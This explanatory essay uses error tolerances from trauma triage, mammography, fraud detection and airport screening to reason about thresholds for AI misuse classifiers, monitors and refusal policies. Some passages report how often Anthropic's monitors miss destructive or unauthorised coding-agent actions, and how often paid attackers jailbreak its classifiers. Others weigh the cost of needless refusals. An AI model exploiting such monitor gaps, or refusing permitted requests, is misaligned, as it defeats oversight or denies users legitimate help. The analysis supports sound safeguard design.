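# Setting thresholds for AI safeguards with error tolerances from triage, cancer screening, fraud detection and airport security

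## The two kinds of error and the limits institutions write down

An error tolerance is a stated limit on how often a screening system may be wrong. Ambulance services, cancer screening programmes, banks and airports all sort large numbers of mostly harmless cases to find a few serious ones. They miss some serious cases and flag some harmless ones. In each of these fields, a professional body or regulator has set a numerical limit on the errors it will accept, which is called a codified tolerance.

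Developers of AI models have a similar sorting job, which they do with misuse classifiers, monitors and refusal policies. A misuse classifier is an automated system that looks for and blocks harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers from written rules about what to allow. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals (the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention). A monitor watches a model's conversations, reasoning or actions and blocks or escalates some of them. The monitor in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* checks commands that a coding agent is about to run and stops those that look destructive or that the user never authorised. A refusal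 policy is the set of rules by which a developer trains the model itself to decline or limit an answer. For instance, Anthropic trains Claude to decline to help with harmful illegal activities, but it took advice from a crisis-support organisation so that Claude would discuss self-harm with some nuance instead of refusing to engage.

Each of these safeguards needs a threshold for what to block. Wherever the developer sets it, the safeguard will block some harmless users and let some harmful requests through. The question is whether the written error tolerances used in triage, cancer screening, fraud detection and airport security can help a developer choose that threshold.

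### Four rates and a worked example

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful or serious case that it fails to flag. Raw counts of either mean little without a denominator, and the standard rates differ mainly in which denominator they use.

In an invented example, an AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 76% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

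| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful cases ÷ all cases | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| Recall, or sensitivity | flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases | 76% |
| False positive rate | flagged harmless cases ÷ all harmless cases | 0.05% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | flagged harmful cases ÷ all flagged cases | about 0.15% |

The classifier catches about 8 of the 10 harmful exchanges and misses about 2. It also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, which is 0.05% of nearly 10 million. Only about one flag in 660 is a real case. That fraction is the classifier's precision, which is easy to confuse with its recall, the 76% of harmful exchanges it catches.

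If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

With $b$ at one in a million, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by so much that nearly all flags are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.15% to 0.2%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 1.5%. The base rate has a larger effect than either, since the same classifier would have a precision of 94% if 1% of exchanges were harmful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives a less extreme example. At a base rate of 1%, one detector had a precision of 57% and an ensemble only 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

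Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly, is close to useless when harm is this rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate in the example. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a language model reason before it classified improved its accuracy at detecting unsafe text and hallucinations, but lowered its recall at the very low false positive rates, often below 1%, that a deployed service needs.

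Rates this low are also hard to measure. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries on hundreds of synthetic prompts and found a detection rate of 94.8% with no false positives. But even if, say, 300 harmless prompts produce no false positives, the result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. At 10 million exchanges a day, a 1% rate would produce 100,000 false flags daily.

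### Moving the threshold and replacing the test

Most classifiers give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a case. Each threshold produces one recall and one false positive rate, and this pair is the system's operating point. Lowering the threshold flags more true positives and more false positives, so recall and the false positive rate rise together.

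*CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, gives two operating points for a single classifier, which it tested on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all adversarial in style. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier had a recall of 88.9% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. At 0.2, the figures were 95.5% and 16.2%. The lower threshold caught about 132 more harmful requests and set off 20 more false alarms, a ratio that looks favorable because the test set held nearly ten harmful requests for every harmless one. If the same rates applied to the 10 million exchanges, the lower threshold would catch on average less than one extra harmful exchange a day and flag an extra 950,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than adversarial requests, so the real number of extra false alarms would be smaller, but the lower threshold would still be a poor choice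 unless a single miss were extremely harmful. The cost ratio is the number of false positives one judges to be as bad as one miss, and one can calculate a threshold from it.

A better test can reduce one error without increasing the other. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared two ways of detecting misuse of an AI agent for hacking. One was a language model that read the agent's transcript, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the agent's internal activations as it generated text. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. The language model caught 72.7% of harmful passages and the probe caught 93.1%, so the probe missed about a quarter as many. The team had trained the probe on labels from its own annotation process, which probably gave the probe a slight advantage over a general-purpose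 model, but the gap is large.

Both error rates can also fall at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers for queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system refused 0.073% of real user queries, and the newest refused 0.050%. The rate at which paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities also fell, from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. The drop in refusals is solid, but the drop in vulnerabilities is less certain because it rests on one successful attack in 198,000 attempts, where the older system's rate would predict about four. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer queries (0.036% and 0.038%) but let more attacks through than the newest, so the last step of the redesign was partly a trade of more refusals for fewer successful attacks.

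### Forms of written limit

Institutions have written their tolerances in at least five forms, and each form restricts a different quantity.

| Form | What the institution limits | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on misses | the share of serious cases that go unflagged | triage of injured patients |
| Band for the share flagged | flagged cases as a share of all cases, with a floor and a ceiling | mammography |
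| Minimum precision | the share of flagged cases that turn out to be serious | cancer screening |
| Limit on total losses | money lost to fraud as a share of money handled | card and online payments |
| Certified detection rate | the share of test threats that equipment must detect before it enters service | airport screening |

A hospital could meet a limit on misses by treating every patient as an emergency, so such a limit usually comes with a second number. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* reports that the American College of Surgeons wants undertriage (misses) below 5% and overtriage (false alarms) below 35%. In mammography, a target range for the share of women called back helps identify radiologists who call back far too many or far too few, but a radiologist could stay within the range while calling back the wrong women. (Mammographers call this share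 the "recall rate", which is different from recall in the sense of sensitivity.) A minimum precision gets harder to meet as the disease gets rarer, even if the test stays the same. Limits on fraud losses weight misses by their size but don't count the customers whose honest payments the bank declined. A certified detection rate applies only to the threats used in the test, and an attacker may bring a different one.

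AI developers have so far tended to write down a ceiling on false positives. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They ruled out any combination that exceeded one of three limits on false positives: an extra 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use; 5% on single questions from WildChat; and an extra 5% on a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and Alfano and colleagues used their 5% limit in the same way. With this approach, recall is whatever level the classifier reaches while staying under the ceiling.

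The surgeons set a tight limit on misses and a loose one on false alarms, partly because of the base rate. In one large Ontario study, about 13% of the injured patients had severe injuries, and a trauma system with that base rate can accept many false alarms for each patient it saves. A service with one harmful exchange in a million cannot accept a ratio of false alarms to real cases close to that without interrupting many users.

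### What the percentage is a percentage of

A limit of "no more than 35% false alarms" has at least two readings. If it means 35% of all harmless exchanges, a classifier at the limit in the invented example would interrupt 3.5 million of them a day. If it means 35% of flagged exchanges, a classifier that catches 8 harmful exchanges could flag no more than about 4 harmless ones.

The readings give very different results in Ontario. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, counted 28,494 patients with minor injuries who went straight to a trauma centre, a hospital with specialist teams for severe injuries. They were 12.3% of the study's patients with minor injuries and 52.9% of all its patients who went straight to a trauma centre. Ontario would meet a 35% ceiling only by the first figure. That figure would have been even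 lower if the team had included people whom other hospitals treated and sent straight home.

Misses have the same problem. Swedish hospitals call a full trauma team for patients who seem to have the worst injuries. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) found 50 severely injured patients for whom five hospitals had not called a full team. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who came in without a full team alert, just within the College's 5% limit, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. The College divides misses by all patients without a full alert, while the Swedish national guidelines divide them by all severely injured patients, which gives the ordinary miss rate, 100% minus recall (Lapidus, Bäckström and colleagues, 2024, *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured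 patients*).

The College's denominator can make an improvement look like a decline. When the Swedish hospitals adopted new criteria, the number of missed patients fell from 50 to 39, and the share of severely injured patients they missed fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. But the hospitals had also stopped sending smaller teams to hundreds of people with trivial injuries. This removed those people from the registry, and therefore from the denominator, so undertriage by the College's method rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, above the limit. Neither change was statistically significant, but a hospital that managed itself by the College's number would have wrongly concluded that its triage had got worse.

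An error limit can also be reused for a rate with a different denominator from the one it was set for. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* looked for the best threshold for a score that predicts death in injured children. Because only 0.07% of the children died, the study replaced the usual method of calculation, which understates misses when most injuries are minor, with the miss rate and the false positive rate. It kept the ceilings of 5% and 35%, which the College had set for different quantities.

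Sometimes the choice of denominator hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe their 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, while Anthropic's announcement gives it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the invented example, where one exchange in a million is harmful, the system refuses 0.0501% of all exchanges and 0.0500% of harmless ones.

Often, though, an institution divides by whatever it can count. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, a study of a Norwegian trauma centre, measured false alarms as a share of team alerts rather than of all patients with minor injuries. The hospital treated about 3,400 such patients a year, but the group was hard to define and hardly anyone would have considered them for a trauma team. AI developers have the opposite difficulty. They can count harmless traffic in the millions, but a harmful case that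 nobody flagged usually leaves no record, whereas a hospital eventually finds out how badly its patients were hurt. Anthropic measured the false positive rate of its auto mode monitor, 0.4%, on 10,000 real actions. It measured the miss rate, 17%, on only 52, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before a case can be added. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so nobody could tell from them whether the monitor met a ceiling of 20%.

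## How relative costs fix a threshold

Even a hospital that knew its error rates exactly would have to decide how many unnecessary trauma alerts it would accept to avoid one more missed patient. It could then calculate the threshold with simple arithmetic.

### The probability at which flagging pays

Let $F$ be the cost of a false positive and $M$ the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision for the same case. $F$ is how much worse it is to flag a harmless case than to leave it alone, and $M$ is how much worse it is to ignore a harmful case than to flag it. If a case has probability $p$ of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $pM$. Flagging is cheaper when

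$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If one miss is as bad as 99 false positives, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Only the ratio of $M$ to $F$ matters, so both can be measured in dollars, deaths or any other shared unit.

When a threshold is low, most of the cases near it are harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Suppose that refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest customer costs it $20, approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraud loses all of it. Then the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A single threshold would be too strict for small payments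 or too lax for large ones.

Correct decisions can have costs too. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) consider a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. $M$ is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. If treatment were so ineffective that a detected cancer cost 85, $M$ would be only 10 and the threshold would be 33%. Similarly, if a user blocked by an AI safeguard can easily get the same answer elsewhere, a miss does little extra damage, even when the harm itself is severe.

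Costs are easily counted twice. Elkan criticises a well-known set of costs for German loan applications, which puts the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1 (the lost profit), approving a bad one at 5, and either correct decision at 0. A bank that rejects an applicant ends up with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so these figures give the wrong total profit. They still give the right threshold, 1/6 (17%), because the rule uses only the difference in cost between approving and rejecting each kind of customer. But a bank that counted the lost profit both as a cost of rejecting and as a gain from approving would double $F$ and raise the threshold to 29%.

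A threshold sets the minimum risk at which a case is flagged, so precision, the share of all flagged cases that are real, can be much higher. Using the ovarian model with a 6% threshold means accepting 16 false alarms for each cancer among the patients just above the threshold. Yet 64% of all the patients it flagged had cancer, because most of them were well above the threshold. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends an urgent cancer referral at a 3% risk. That figure implies a cost ratio of about 32 if it applies to each patient's own risk, but not if it is an average over everyone referred.

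Doctors know the rule as the treatment threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to cases where a doctor can order a further test before deciding. This produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test first in between. For example, suppose the cost ratio is 99, which puts the treatment threshold at 1%, and a free, harmless test has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The test is worth running when the probability of disease is between about 0.1% and 8%. Outside that range, neither result would move the probability across the 1% threshold, so the test could not change the decision. The range is narrower if the test has a cost or risk of its own.

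### Adjusting for the base rate

The 1% threshold applies to a probability that already takes the base rate into account. Many classifiers produce a score that doesn't, and for these it is easier to work with the likelihood ratio: how many times more often harmful cases produce the evidence in question than harmless cases do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm before the test by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. With a base rate of $b$, the rule becomes: flag when

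$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{F}{M}$$

With a cost ratio of 99 and a base rate of 1 in 10, the cutoff is about 0.09. The system should flag a case even when the evidence suggests it is harmless, unless harmless cases produce that evidence at least 11 times as often as harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the cutoff is about 1,010, so only very strong evidence justifies a flag.

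Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic has. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which assumes that harmful cases look the same in training as in real traffic, and that harmless cases do too. If half the training examples were harmful but only 1 in 100,000 real cases is, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a true probability of about 1%.

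The number of false positives that come with a recall target also depends on the base rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes an illustrative mammography test in which lowering the threshold raises recall from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 20% to 50%. The last column of the table shows this trade-off in three populations.

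| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed to flag (cost ratio 99) | Score needed from a classifier trained on half harmful cases | Extra false positives per extra harmful case caught, going from 80% to 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 8% | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,010 | 99.9% | 200,000 |

An institution that requires 95% recall from this test in all three populations is therefore treating a miss as at least 18 times as bad as a false positive in the first population and at least 200,000 times as bad in the last, perhaps without intending either ratio.

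Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The same thresholds applied to low-risk blood donors, about 30 in 100,000 of whom had the virus, and to visitors to methadone clinics, about 45,000 in 100,000 of whom did. Swets, a psychologist who worked on signal detection, used HIV testing as one of two examples in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), where he complained that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation.

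The trade-off curve shows what this implied. It plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and is usually called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Its slope at a given threshold is how many percentage points recall rises when the false positive rate rises by one point. The slope equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the cutoff above. Swets and colleagues report a slope of 0.40 for one widely used HIV test at its approved threshold. If the test's curve was the same in every population, that threshold was optimal for the low-risk donors only if a miss was about 8,300 times as bad as a false positive, and for the clinic visitors only if it was about 3 times as bad. Throwing away 8,300 pints of good blood to stop one infected pint may be defensible, but it is hard to see why the ratio should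 be so much lower for clinic visitors, for whom a false positive usually meant only another test.

Statistical shortcuts can hide the same problem. A popular way to choose a medical cutoff is to maximise Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this implicitly sets the cost of a miss relative to a false positive at $(1-b)/b$, where $b$ is the base rate. A miss counts as much as three false positives if 25% of people have the disease, but only a third as much as one false positive if 75% have it. Smits remarks that an oncologist would hardly value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because men get it more often. At a base rate of one in a million, the index would treat a miss as a million times as bad as a false positive.

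Some philosophers argue that moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist requires. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to argue that setting this threshold also requires information about base rates.

### Net benefit

Many institutions cannot agree on an exact cost ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to compare tests over a range of ratios. For a threshold probability $t$ and $n$ cases,

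$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last fraction is $F/M$, so the formula counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts false positives at the exchange rate the threshold implies. Flagging nobody always scores zero. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) illustrate the exchange rate with the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They then tested a prediction model on 740 men, about a quarter of whom had cancer. The model did better than biopsying every man at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. Most men's own thresholds probably lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was worth using for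 nearly all of them, whatever their exact preferences.

The same calculation works for the AI service in the invented example, whose classifier catches on average 7.6 of the day's 10 harmful exchanges and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the false positives cancel out about 50 catches, so the service would be better off with no classifier. The classifier becomes worthwhile when a miss is at least about 660 times as bad as a false positive. When a miss is more than about 4.2 million times as bad, it would be better to block every exchange. Most people could probably agree that the true ratio for a serious weapons request lies between those two figures. Net benefit can therefore show that this classifier is better than nothing without an exact value for the ratio, but choosing the best threshold requires a narrower range.

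### Capping one error

The Neyman–Pearson approach sets a threshold without using costs. Someone states the highest acceptable rate for one kind of error, and the designer then makes the rate of the other kind as low as possible. Swets and colleagues describe the approach as suitable when people can say that a false positive rate of, for example, 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. Anthropic sets limits of this kind on its classifiers' false positives.

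Rigollet and Tong (2011) point out in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* that nobody can observe a classifier's true error rate, so a developer who caps that rate can at best guarantee that it stays under the cap with high probability. If the developer tunes the threshold until the rate on a test sample exactly equals the cap, the true rate may well be higher. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, describes a remedy, which is to rank the test cases by score and set the threshold with enough margin to allow for chance.

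Showing that an error rate is below a low cap takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, a developer needs about 6,000 harmless test cases, even if the classifier flags none of them. For a 5% cap on misses, 59 harmful cases are enough at the same confidence level if the classifier catches them all. Anthropic tested its auto mode monitor on 52 real harmful cases, which would have been too few to show a miss rate below 5% even if the monitor had caught them all.

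A cap on false positives is attractive because it needs no estimate of the base rate, but for the same reason it doesn't adjust when the base rate changes. The cap fixes the likelihood-ratio cutoff, so when harm becomes ten times rarer, the cost ratio that would justify the cap becomes ten times as high. If attacks become ten times as common, a developer who keeps to the cap will leave the threshold unchanged, whereas the cost rule would lower it.

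### Planning for the worst base rate

When nobody knows the base rate, a minimax rule chooses the threshold whose worst case is least bad. Let $f$ be the false positive rate and $r$ the recall. If every case were harmless, the average cost per case would be $fF$. If every case were harmful, it would be $(1-r)M$. Any mixture falls between the two, so the worst case is the larger one, and the best threshold makes them equal:

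$$fF = (1-r)M$$

The minimax rule is very cautious. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves that fit the illustrative mammography test above, the rule would flag about 77% of harmless cases at a cost ratio of 99. The cost rule would give the same threshold if 12% of cases were harmful. A milder version of the minimax rule covers only a plausible range of base rates. If the whole range is below 12%, this version is the same as applying the cost rule with the highest base rate in the range, which is a reasonable way to be careful.

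### Rare and catastrophic harm

Cracks in aircraft wings are rare, but missing one can kill everyone on board. Swets and colleagues note that weighing lives against dollars suggests a lenient threshold for reporting a crack, but that cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict threshold tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. In practice, inspectors had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses electromagnetic fields. The technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Differences in skill explain some of this spread, but some technicians were also far more willing than others to report a crack. An agreed threshold, even a poorly justified one, would have removed some of that inconsistency.

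Suppose that one exchange in a million is harmful and that a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive (some people object to putting any such number on a catastrophe). The cost rule then gives a probability threshold of one in a million, and no classifier's probability estimates are accurate at that level. Elkan discusses a related problem with simple Bayesian classifiers, which tend to rank cases in the right order but often give probabilities that are far too extreme, and recommends finding a suitable cutoff by experiment.

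The likelihood-ratio version is easier to use and gives a cutoff of about 1, but this cutoff depends on the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio, and both are uncertain. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the right cutoff could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01 the service would block nearly everything, and at 100 it would block only requests with strong evidence against them. For rare catastrophes, the cost rule is therefore better for checking whether a threshold is defensible than for calculating one.

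The minimax rule does worse. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, and the bell curves are the same, it would flag about 99.9% of harmless cases, which would effectively close the service. The rule guards against a world in which every user is an attacker, which no real service faces. A cap on false positives gives the most usable answer, since a limit of 0.05% means about 5,000 interruptions a day however bad the harm is. But the limit would be the same for stolen passwords as for a pandemic pathogen, so a developer who sets one still has to judge how serious each kind of misuse is.

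### Working back from a limit to a cost ratio

If an institution has chosen the best operating point for its own values, one can reverse the rule and recover those values. With $S$ for the slope of the trade-off curve at that point,

$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{S}$$

A pair of error rates is not enough to determine the cost ratio, because curves with very different slopes can pass through the same point. The surgeons' limits for triage are at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage. If these are read as an ordinary miss rate and false positive rate, and about 13% of patients have severe injuries, as in Ontario, a hospital exactly at those limits could have a cost ratio anywhere from about 2.5 to 87. Below that range, it would do better to send nobody to a trauma centre, and above it, to send everybody. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same error rates would put the ratio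 between about 37,000 and 1.3 million.

Mammography data allow a narrower estimate. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, fitted trade-off curves to data from a large screening trial in which 0.59% of women had cancer. Their preferred estimate was that finding one cancer was worth as much as avoiding 162 false positives, but other reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave values from 66 to 227.

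Dutch radiologists seem to put a lower value on finding an extra cancer, or a higher one on avoiding a false alarm. For *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 of them scored mammograms for suspicion during their normal work and judged 2.26% of the 40,829 readings abnormal. Raising that share by half a percentage point would find an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 readings, with about 35 extra false positives for each. Lowering it by the same amount would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid about 18 false positives for each. If the current threshold is right, the cost ratio is between 18 and 35. The radiologists made only about 3 false positives for each cancer they caught, which would suggest a much lower ratio, but as with the ovarian model, that average doesn't show the trade-off near the threshold.

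Both estimates assume that the radiologists were already using the threshold that best fit their values, which neither study can confirm. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch threshold seems to optimise the trade-off, mainly because the gain in cancers detected levels off just beyond it. But that levelling off does not determine how many false positives it is worth accepting to find one more cancer. Someone who would accept 100 should want the Dutch to call back more women, even though each additional cancer found would bring more false positives than the last.

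It is safer to agree on the costs before setting the limits. In *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007) recommend that researchers developing a cancer test agree on the base rate, the cost ratio and the recall they need before calculating the false positive rate they can allow. In their example of a screening test for colon cancer, the base rate is 300 in 100,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive. The researchers should therefore keep lowering the threshold only while each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least about 3.3 points of recall.

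## Field triage: a ceiling on missed serious injuries

In field triage, an ambulance crew has a few minutes to decide whether to take an injured person to an ordinary hospital or a trauma centre. The United States grades its trauma centres, and Levels I and II take the worst injuries. The crew cannot scan for internal bleeding, so it relies on what it can see and measure, such as blood pressure, alertness, obvious wounds and, after a crash, the state of the car.

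Here undertriage means taking a seriously injured patient to a hospital that can't treat the worst injuries, and overtriage means taking a patient with minor injuries to a trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons sets limits of 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage.

There is good evidence that missing a serious injury raises the patient's risk of death. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) cites a national study in which severely injured adults were 25% less likely to die at a Level I trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital. It also cites an Ontario study of 11,398 severely injured patients, in which those who went first to an ordinary hospital had 24% higher odds of death. An unnecessary trip to a trauma centre usually does the patient no medical harm, but it uses up staff and beds.

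### Where 5% and 35% came from

The first triage guideline dates from 1976, according to *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022). Ten years later the College published a decision scheme for ambulance crews, which it has revised several times. Its manual for trauma centres gives the error limits, and *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) traces how the wording of those limits changed. In 2006 the College wrote that it was "generally agreed" that 25% to 50% overtriage was acceptable to keep undertriage below 5%. In 2014 it kept the 5% limit and wrote that "most agree" on 25% to 35% overtriage. Davis and colleagues looked for studies that validated either version and found none.

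The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) explains that the limit on misses is tighter because a miss can kill or disable a patient by delaying treatment, whereas an unnecessary trip mainly wastes money and effort. The limit is 5% for trauma systems that count every patient above a certain injury score, and 1% or less for those that count only potentially preventable deaths at ordinary hospitals. It makes sense for the 5% limit to be looser, since many patients above that score would survive at either kind of hospital. But the College doesn't explain why it chose 5%, and it gives no calculation for either number.

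The meaning of the overtriage limit has also changed. In the 2014 manual, the 35% is a share of all patients whom crews take to a trauma centre. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues cite the same manual for the 35%, but define overtriage as a share of all patients with minor to moderate injuries. The older 50% allowance changed in a similar way when *The trade-offs in field trauma triage* (Newgard, Hsia and colleagues, 2013) restated it as a specificity of at least 50%, which is a false positive rate of at most 50%.

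The table assumes that 130 of 1,000 injured patients have serious injuries (about the same share as in Ontario) and that crews take 95% of those 130 to a trauma centre. The figures are the largest number of patients with minor injuries who could go there too.

| Overtriage limit | As a share of patients taken to a trauma centre | As a share of patients with minor injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 123 | 435 |
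| 35% | 66 | 304 |

Changing the denominator made the 35% limit more than four times as loose in this example. At the newer limit, 71% of patients arriving at the trauma centre would have minor injuries.

The 2014 manual defines a serious injury differently for the two errors. For undertriage, it means a high injury score. For overtriage, the College suggests a wider definition that includes anyone who died, stayed in hospital for more than 48 hours, or went to intensive care or an operating theatre. A patient with a simple broken hip who needs surgery meets only the wider definition, so the crew's choice of hospital doesn't count as an error either way.

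The College calls 5% an "optimal goal" and requires trauma centres to review their errors. Davis and colleagues note that a centre can be marked as deficient for not reviewing possible undertriage and overtriage every quarter. The limit therefore seems to be more a reason to investigate than a condition of approval, which may help explain why it has survived even though so few trauma systems meet it.

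### Whether crews and hospitals can meet the target

The standard US field criteria satisfy the newer overtriage limit but miss too many serious injuries. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme for adult trauma patients*, a Korean study, cites an evaluation by Newgard's group that found a recall of 85.8% and a false positive rate of 31.3%. If the trade-off follows the usual bell-curve model, raising recall to 95% would raise the false positive rate to about 53%. With Ontario's base rate of 13%, crews would make about 16 more unnecessary trips for each extra serious injury they caught.

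American guidelines have moved in the opposite direction, with a similar ratio of unnecessary trips to missed patients. Sasser and colleagues describe a study of 11,892 patients at three trauma centres, which estimated that the 2006 criteria would send 1,423 fewer patients to a trauma centre but miss 78 more who needed one. That is about 17 unnecessary trips avoided for each extra miss. Another analysis estimated that fully adopting the 2006 criteria would save $568 million a year. The two ratios are rough and come from different populations, but anyone who approves of the 2006 change would have trouble defending the 5% target, which requires the reverse exchange.

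A better test would help, but the best current models do not meet both limits either. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury* (Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a machine-learning model trained on 47,357 Swedish patients and tested on 29,709 Norwegian ones. Norway's actual undertriage was 56.0% and its overtriage 30.6%. The model alone cut undertriage to 5.0%, but with 61.0% overtriage.

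Bakidou and colleagues also report that combining the model with the actual triage decisions would reduce undertriage to 2.7% and overtriage to 19.7%. No fixed rule for combining two yes-or-no answers could achieve both rates. If crews took patients to a trauma centre whenever either answer was yes, overtriage would be at least 61.0%, and if they required both, undertriage would be at least 56.0%. The combined figures seem to count an error only when the model and the actual decision were both wrong, so achieving them would require someone to know in advance which of the two to trust.

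A hospital can correct a crew's miss by transferring the patient, but often it doesn't. Becker's Hospital Review summarises a study in the *Archives of Surgery* of more than 93,000 adults first examined at hospitals that were not trauma centres. Undertriage was 69% and overtriage was 53%. To get undertriage below 5%, these hospitals would have had to transfer about five times as many patients a year. The study tested doctors' transfer decisions, so it is weak evidence about ambulance crews, whose own rates are usually lower. More recent data look only slightly better. The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) reports that in 2019, hospitals below Level II kept 58% of the severely injured adults who came to them first.

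*Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (Xiang, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) estimated the combined result of crews' and hospitals' decisions nationwide. In 2010, 34.0% of severely injured patients got their main treatment outside a Level I or II trauma centre. To take them all, those centres would have needed to treat 51.5% more severely injured patients. By the same figures, reducing the share treated elsewhere to 5% would have required them to treat about 44% more. Both increases leave out the patients with minor injuries whom crews and hospitals would also have sent there while trying to miss fewer serious cases.

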